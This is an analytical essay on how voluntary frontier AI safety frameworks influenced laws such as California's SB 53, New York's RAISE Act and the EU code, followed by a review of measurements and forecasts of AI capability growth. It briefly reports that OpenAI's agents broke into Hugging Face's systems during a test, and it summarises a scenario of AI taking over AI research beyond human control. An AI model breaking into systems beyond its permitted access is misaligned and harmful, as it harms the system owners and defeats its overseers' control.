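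In *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, Druckman and Valdes (2019) ran a survey experiment in which US state legislators responded to a message from a constituent. If the message mentioned private politics, meaning efforts to change what companies do without passing a law, both Republicans and Democrats became less likely to engage with the constituent. Republicans also became less likely to say they would take action or change their position. Druckman and Valdes suggest that legislators expect less credit for a change companies are already making, and may feel less needed. If so, voluntary action could forestall a law even if voters wanted the law as much as before. But the legislators only said what they would do about one message. Lobbyists, party leaders and sometimes companies that want their own promises made compulsory for their rivals also influence what happens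 to a real bill.

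## What lawmakers did after the frameworks appeared

The people who promoted the first frameworks expected governments to turn them into law. Their critics expected governments to accept the companies' promises and pass weak laws or none. Politicians have since passed, vetoed and rewritten enough bills to test both predictions, although the result depends on what counts as turning a framework into law.

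### The predictions of 2023

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presented the early frameworks as a testbed for later rules. Companies could try out tests and thresholds quickly, outsiders could criticise them, and regulators could later draw on the results and hire the people who had done the work. METR expected outsiders to demand higher standards than the companies had set themselves. Readers worried that it seemed to be offering the policies as a good substitute for regulation, so a month after publication METR edited the page to say that it doesn't intend them as one, "now or in the future".

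Hubinger (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made the most definite forecast. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he described a sequence in which companies first make a commitment and governments then "use it as a basis to enact hard regulation". He thought governments deal well with an industry in which 80 percent of companies have accepted a standard and the rest are going ahead without it, because the remedy is obvious.

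Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that frameworks would help regulation. He wrote that they show regulators what companies can already do, make serious precautions look legitimate, and build up the procedures that many kinds of regulation would need. He added that he "would have significant reservations" about frameworks if he thought they made regulation harder, so his support depends at least partly on a factual question.

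Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, named two ways the plan could go wrong. Governments might choose not to regulate, or they might "simply enshrine" the companies' policies instead of doing something more ambitious. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, thought this risk fairly low. He expected any industry standard to serve as a minimum if there was strong political support for stricter rules than the companies wanted, and he thought even a modest standard would be a gain if there wasn't.

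Critics replied at once. A commenter under Christiano's post wrote that the policies created a perception of safety, distracted from existing harms and supported regulatory capture. Some safety advocates also feared that policymakers would view the companies' promises too favourably.

Because of Karnofsky's second risk, counting laws won't settle the matter. A law can copy a framework by making a company publish its own safety rules and follow them, or it can go further by letting someone other than the company set the standard or stop a release. Hubinger hoped that governments would make the rules stronger than the companies' versions, and Christiano thought the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. By their standards, a law that only copies a framework is a partial success, though some of their critics had warned about this outcome and consider it a failure.

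### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature tried the stronger kind of law first. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued to enforce it.

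Both chambers passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Anthropic had asked for changes and, after Wiener made some of them, judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

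Newsom did not argue that the companies' frameworks made a law unnecessary. If the frameworks stopped SB 1047, they did so indirectly, perhaps by making the danger seem less urgent to him or to people who might have campaigned harder for the bill. The record does not rule this out, but open opposition from several of the state's most powerful companies is enough to explain the veto.

The advocates' plan looked weak at the start of 2025, when a commenter on Hubinger's post saw no likely path to 80 percent of companies having reasonable policies in time. The commenter also doubted that US companies would soon face durable regulation that enforced such policies.

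### Laws in the form of a framework

Newsom signed a different bill by Wiener exactly a year after the veto. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The voluntary frameworks cover largely the same topics.

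The act also adds duties that the companies had not imposed on themselves. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger. The act counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, both far below the threshold in OpenAI's framework.

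However, SB 53 leaves the content of the safeguards to each company. A company must address every topic the act lists, but it can promise little on most of them. It may also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Eight weeks after the act took effect, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, and nothing in the act prevented this. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company with these duties.

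New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's SB 53, and the rewrite removed the ban. The amended act still goes a little beyond SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a new state office will oversee them, and the penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

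The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework with levels of risk and criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, and not to proceed with a model that fails those criteria. It must send the framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, let independent evaluators test the model. Every signatory must address four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had stopped tracking harmful manipulation in its own framework three months before the code was published.

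Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's duties apply to every such developer that sells in the EU. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the act's timetable, since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still write their own frameworks, as they do in California, but in the EU a public authority can reject them.

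Frameworks can acquire some legal force without a new statute. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that courts often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. Once most developers test for a danger, a developer that skips the test is easier to sue. This route works only after someone has been harmed, so it does little to reassure people who fear a catastrophe.

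In early 2025, Wildeford also compared AI with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and governments later built them into regulations. He worried that this process took decades and that there would not be as much time with AI. SB 53 took effect 27 months after Anthropic's first policy. That is quick for legislation, but five months later the head of Anthropic called this kind of law inadequate.

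### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC says no president or agency can override state laws this way, and it has contested every federal move to preempt them since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

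Unlike forestalling, preemption overrides laws that states have already passed, and a preempting law can itself be strict. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years while also requiring twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal programmes into law.

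The draft offered compulsory audits, which go beyond anything in SB 53, in exchange for preemption. One safety group still complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. By December 2026 Congress had passed no preemption law, and state laws remained in place.

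### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, after a lunch at the White House, Trump and six companies signed a one-page document. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump posted it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

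The companies promised four things:

- to put "robust internal controls" on their models, covering capabilities, alignment and unauthorised access to computer systems
- to give the staff who oversee those controls enough authority
- to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work
- to set up a committee of the board to review what the internal and external auditors report

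The document contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) observed in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. The document has no capability thresholds and no conditions for pausing, so in those respects it commits companies to less than most of the voluntary frameworks do.

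Events that day support both predictions. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that "this is a start". But Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Duball describes the pact as a stopgap while Trump opposes a federal law and Congress is stuck.

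The document's origin gives critics another reason for suspicion. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner, and that Zuckerberg then circulated a draft. Johnson has more influence than anyone over which bills the House votes on. Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders were at the lunch, did not sign. If people react as they did in the experiments on environmental programmes, the missing signatures should limit how much the pact weakens support for a law.

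Commentators disagreed about self-regulation. Londono (2026) called the pact in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left questions open, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Shortly before the signing, Wheeler had argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for Brookings, that developers' decisions need to serve the public interest and that self-regulation won't ensure this. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

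In December the companies agreed to deadlines. Each is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a first meeting of the board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and no date applies to the auditors' work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse found no known penalty for missing a deadline.

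An auditor who tests whether controls work would do more than the certifiers of Responsible Care did. But each AI company will choose its own auditor and write the internal standards for its own controls. If auditors judge the controls by those standards, a company with low standards could pass easily.

### Calls for binding tests

In June 2026, three months before the pact, one of its signatories had asked for much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation" of AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models with aircraft and proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse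 a model's release if the risk is unacceptable. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Here a leading developer concedes that neither voluntary rules nor laws like SB 53 are enough any longer. Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois because disclosure was the right aim while the risks were unclear. He thinks the risks have since become clear with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a strong ability to find security flaws. He therefore argues that the danger has outgrown the frameworks, but he doesn't say that they failed. A critic who thinks they never worked would not accept his account of the past.

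Amodei's proposal moves the decision from the company to the state but keeps the frameworks' list of harms almost unchanged. The government could block a model only because of the four dangers, which are close to the ones developers already track. An ethics critic whose main concern is discrimination or surveillance would gain little from the proposal.

Other developers took similar positions. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compared plans by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All three supported independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the federal government's role. Hassabis proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry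 body that would test models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Lawmakers could base a law on such a body or cite it as a reason not to pass one, depending largely on whether the government can overrule it.

Eight days after the Joint Commitment was signed, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a rival plan. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write measurable and enforceable standards. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met them. The plan covers the usual catastrophic risks and also calls for protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of consequential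 decisions. So far it is a list of principles that lacks most of the difficult details.

| Measure | State in December 2026 | Who sets the safety standard | Required outside check | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developer, within a legal ban on unreasonable risk | Yearly audit | A court |
| SB 53 | In force | Developer | None | Only the developer |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Signed, due to start in January 2027 | Developer | None | Only the developer |
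| EU AI Act and code | In force | Developer, subject to EU review | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | European Commission |
| Joint Commitment | Signed, voluntary | Developer | External auditor | Only the developer |
| Amodei's proposal | Proposal | Government or bodies it authorises | Tests by a third party | Government |
| Cantwell's proposal | Proposal | NIST | Audit before release | An auditor, by withholding approval |

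### Did the frameworks bring about the laws?

The frameworks clearly influenced the form of the laws. SB 53 and the European code both require a kind of document that barely existed before Anthropic published one in 2023, with thresholds, safeguards and lines of responsibility in much the same arrangement. Christiano's claim that frameworks would inform regulation has held up well.

It is much harder to show that the laws exist because of the frameworks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators were already adding rules for general-purpose models when Anthropic published its policy. In California, Wiener announced the outline of a bill in September 2023, days before that policy appeared, and METR's post that month cites a California state senator's press release as an early discussion of responsible scaling. The frameworks and the Californian bills probably both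 came from a small group of people who worried about the same dangers and talked to each other. Lawmakers might well have introduced bills even if no company had written a framework, though perhaps with different contents.

The effects of elections have been easier to trace. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as steps that companies could take at once while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". In October 2023, an executive order required the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The sequence Hubinger had described was then under way in Washington for about fifteen months, until Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, for reasons unrelated to any company's framework.

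Incidents explain much of the timing in 2026. Amodei attributes his change of position to what Mythos Preview could do, and the White House lunch came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and several developers called for a slower pace. Governments may respond to an incident with a law or a quick pledge. The break-in has also led to a class action against OpenAI in California under the state's computer fraud law.

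Lobbying helps to explain which laws survived. Companies strongly opposed the two American bills that would have stopped a dangerous release, and governors vetoed one and cut back the other. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own rules. Karnofsky expected industry standards to serve as a minimum if there was enough political support for stricter rules. Large majorities in polls favour stricter rules, but American state law has so far stayed close to the minimum. Either he meant something other than popularity in polls by political support, or he was too optimistic.

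The two vetoed or weakened bills differ as evidence on whether a mild version crowds out a strong one. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when no milder law was available, and California had no frontier AI law for the next year. As Christiano would have expected, the lack of a weaker alternative did not save the stronger bill. Hochul had a strong bill before her and replaced it with milder text from California's SB 53. Without SB 53, she might have signed more of the original or vetoed all of it. The critics' case is strongest here, but SB 53 was another state's law and was only partly modelled on the companies' frameworks.

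No known federal law was about to pass when the companies signed the Joint Commitment. Trump already opposed one and Congress was deadlocked, so the pact probably displaced very little legislation in September. It could matter more in 2027, since Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to remain a patchwork but thinks a federal standard is possible. Bill Gates has asked Congress to act immediately and to create a separate AI regulator. Cantwell will probably chair the Commerce Committee again. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

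The new Congress will begin work in the same month as the companies' last deadlines. Opponents of a bill may cite the new auditors and board committees as proof that no law is needed. If that persuades undecided members, it will be the clearest example so far of voluntary commitments forestalling a law. If the bill instead makes the audits compulsory and lets a public body set the standard, the pact will have been the start that Zuckerberg described.

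## Measurements and forecasts of how fast capabilities grow

How much a voluntary framework matters while Congress debates depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a binding law is three years away and that a framework would delay it by two years by reassuring legislators. If the dangerous capability is one year away, the framework will be the only rule in force when it arrives, and the delay makes no difference to this danger. If the capability is fifteen years away, the law will come first even with the delay. The delay does the most harm if the capability arrives between the law's original and delayed dates, for example in four years, because the law would then come a year too late instead of a year early.

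A person needs some view of how fast AI is advancing to judge how bad forestalling would be. The pace also affects how well the frameworks work, since a company that reaches a threshold earlier than expected may not have the safeguards ready.

### Timing tasks by how long they take people

Scores on AI tests have no natural unit, so it is hard to tell from them how fast models are improving. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model has an even chance of success, which it calls the model's 50 percent time horizon.

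The chance of success on a task that takes people time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours has an 80 percent horizon of one hour. The useful horizon for anyone who needs a reliable model is therefore much shorter than the headline figure.

GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish much faster. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

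In January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) revised its estimate of how quickly horizons had doubled since 2023, from every 165 days to every 131. Horizons grow about 4.6-fold a year at the first rate and about 6.9-fold at the second. Over the 27 months between Anthropic's first policy and the start of California's SB 53, they would grow roughly 30-fold at the first rate and 80-fold at the second. The evidence for the faster rate is weaker than these figures suggest, because the old estimate's margin of error, 129 to 211 days, just included the new estimate.

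By May the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, but models are improving at this task. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas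 models a year earlier were clearly below it.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error mostly cancels out of the trend because it affects old and new models alike. It would not cancel if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

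Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look faster than it was while models were in that lower range. It accounts for less of the recent growth, since the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

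### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR's horizons cover public models, but developers have stronger, unreleased ones. From August to October 2026, METR had about two and a half full-time staff examining Anthropic's internal data. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as about 1.3 or as high as about 3.

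The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Different models have taken different tests, so the method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the public version. Anthropic's version relies mostly on its own internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. On Anthropic's index, models since October 2025 have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8.

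That result depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI itself, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is more confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation. METR's reasons are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

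The redactions matter because Anthropic's public and private accounts had differed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research also used a factor of two, so a small difference in wording determined whether readers thought the company was near the threshold or had reached it.

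A randomised experiment avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, which is a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two models on a single task, so it can't show how fast research would go without AI, or how much faster a whole company now works. But a developer could repeat it with each new model, which would give the public a number that doesn't depend on people's estimates of their own productivity.

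### Google DeepMind's contrary report

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress as of October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and a greater organisational effort.

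By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

Google DeepMind may have changed its view, or sped up, in those weeks, but both statements could also have been true at once. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. AI would then be a major cause of the lab's progress without having accelerated it.

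The contrast with Anthropic is also less stark than it looks, because each company chose the benchmarks for its own index and outsiders can't put the two indices on one scale. The published data don't show whether Anthropic is ahead in using AI for research, which would fit the lower figure METR got when it included everyone's models, or whether one of the indices is misleading.

### Better methods and more computing power

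Someone who hopes to regulate AI by limiting computing power needs to know how much of AI's progress comes from computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that the growth in capabilities in recent years had come mainly from better algorithms. He also disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

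An earlier estimate by outsiders supports this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, achieving the same result two years later would take one thirty-sixth of the computing power, so a model that once took 10^26 operations to match would take fewer than 3 × 10^24.

These figures are a problem for laws with a fixed compute threshold. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so a developer that had never trained a model above that size could advance the frontier without being subject to the law's main duties. The capability thresholds in most voluntary frameworks don't go out of date in this way.

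Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed a new kind of voluntary limit. Each lab would promise not to cross certain levels until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. One measure would be pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Both companies have now published their loss curves, which labs rarely do. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become more dangerous while its loss stayed the same.

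| Measure | What it tracks | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Length of well-specified tasks that a public model can do | METR, which publishes its data but keeps some tasks private |
| Anthropic's index | Scores on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's index | The company's own assessment of its models | Google DeepMind |
| Pretraining loss | Skill at predicting text before the second stage of training | Each developer |
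| Ho and colleagues' estimate | Computing power needed for the same performance | Outside researchers |

Companies control the measures that best reflect their unreleased models, and they have reasons to report both fast progress, which impresses investors, and slow progress, which keeps them below their own thresholds. Anthropic has proposed that labs regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Outsiders would still need access to check the numbers.

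### Forecasts that have come due

The best-known forecast with specific dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI systems that take over more and more of AI research until humans can no longer control the progress. The group relied on METR's time horizons, which it has called the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

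In November 2026, two writers checked the scenario and reached opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from METR's finding about Anthropic that research was speeding up several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with OpenAI and Google data on the work their employees actually give to AI. He found that, at 80 percent reliability, the scenario's task lengths were more than 110 times too long for either company.

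Naam found that extrapolations from METR's chart were also far too high. One extrapolation gave an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That was 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam discusses several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could badly distort the result. If more than a fifth of employees' short requests can't be carried out, for example because a file is missing, even a perfect model would not reach 80 percent at any task length. Even so, impossible tasks are part of real work, and they seem unlikely to account for the whole gap.

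Both verdicts on *AI 2027* could be right. A researcher who breaks her work into ten-minute pieces and checks each one may get much more done with a model that could not finish the whole project alone. *AI 2027* would then have correctly predicted the speed-up but overestimated how independently the models would work. That would be fairly good news for a safety framework, since people who check each piece have more chances to notice problems.

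Forecasters have also guessed too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate is well above that range, though its low end of 1.3 matches the top of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's result, taken at face value, points to shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

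Cotra argues that the people at Anthropic must be working much more than twice as fast. Capabilities grow through better methods and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. If computing power still contributes 1, methods have to contribute 3 for the total to double to 4, so work on methods must go three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of about two to three times.

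Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so increasing progress two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas keep getting harder to find. If this compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

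The result depends on the calculation's assumptions. If methods contributed three quarters of the old progress, as they might have if Kaplan is right that they dominate, work on methods would have to go only 2.3 times as fast, which would take about five times as much labour before the final adjustment. Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people are poor judges of this. In May, METR had found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that could affect the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

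### Capability and impact

An accurate forecast of what models can do may still be a poor guide to what happens to society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. For example, factory owners got little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories around them.

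Much of the evidence from 2026 supports the distinction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tests. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

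Revenue growth is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of 8 times in early 2026. Customers don't usually increase their spending that fast on something they can't use. But spending can rise quickly in a few trades, such as programming, while most workplaces change little.

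So Narayanan and Kapoor's view has held up well on how far test scores overstate a model's usefulness at work, but less well so far on how quickly people would start paying for AI. It is least reassuring about catastrophic harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, before any customer had adopted them, and an AI lab that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt them. The resilience they call for would help, but it also takes time to build.

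### Agreeing about the pace

Better measurements could settle some disputes about frameworks. Two safety advocates who disagree only about whether a law could arrive in time would probably agree once they knew how long they had. People with different values might still disagree. Amodei believes that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in September he gave this as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. An accelerationist can accept his figures and conclude that cures and cheap energy are closer than expected, so each month of delay does more harm.

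In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, the safety advocate and the accelerationist move further apart on the framework once they agree that AI is moving fast. Suppose the framework makes a law slightly more likely (d = +0.1), and that faster progress doubles both the catastrophic harm that rules could prevent and the losses from delay, while present harm stays the same. The safety advocate's score for the framework then rises from 6.5 to 12.6, and the accelerationist's falls from −3.6 to −7.4.

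## Weighing present harms against catastrophic harms

An ethics critic can accept every measurement of AI's progress and still think that the frameworks guard against the wrong harms. She usually makes two factual claims, that a catastrophe is improbable and that worrying about one takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. She then makes the value judgement that those people have the stronger claim to help. She could think extinction quite likely and still believe that a company's first duty is to the people it has already harmed. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will end humanity, accepts that it risks other catastrophes, and objects to how much power private companies have over the outcome.

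### The quarrel of September 2026

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's first policy, put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely make such estimates.

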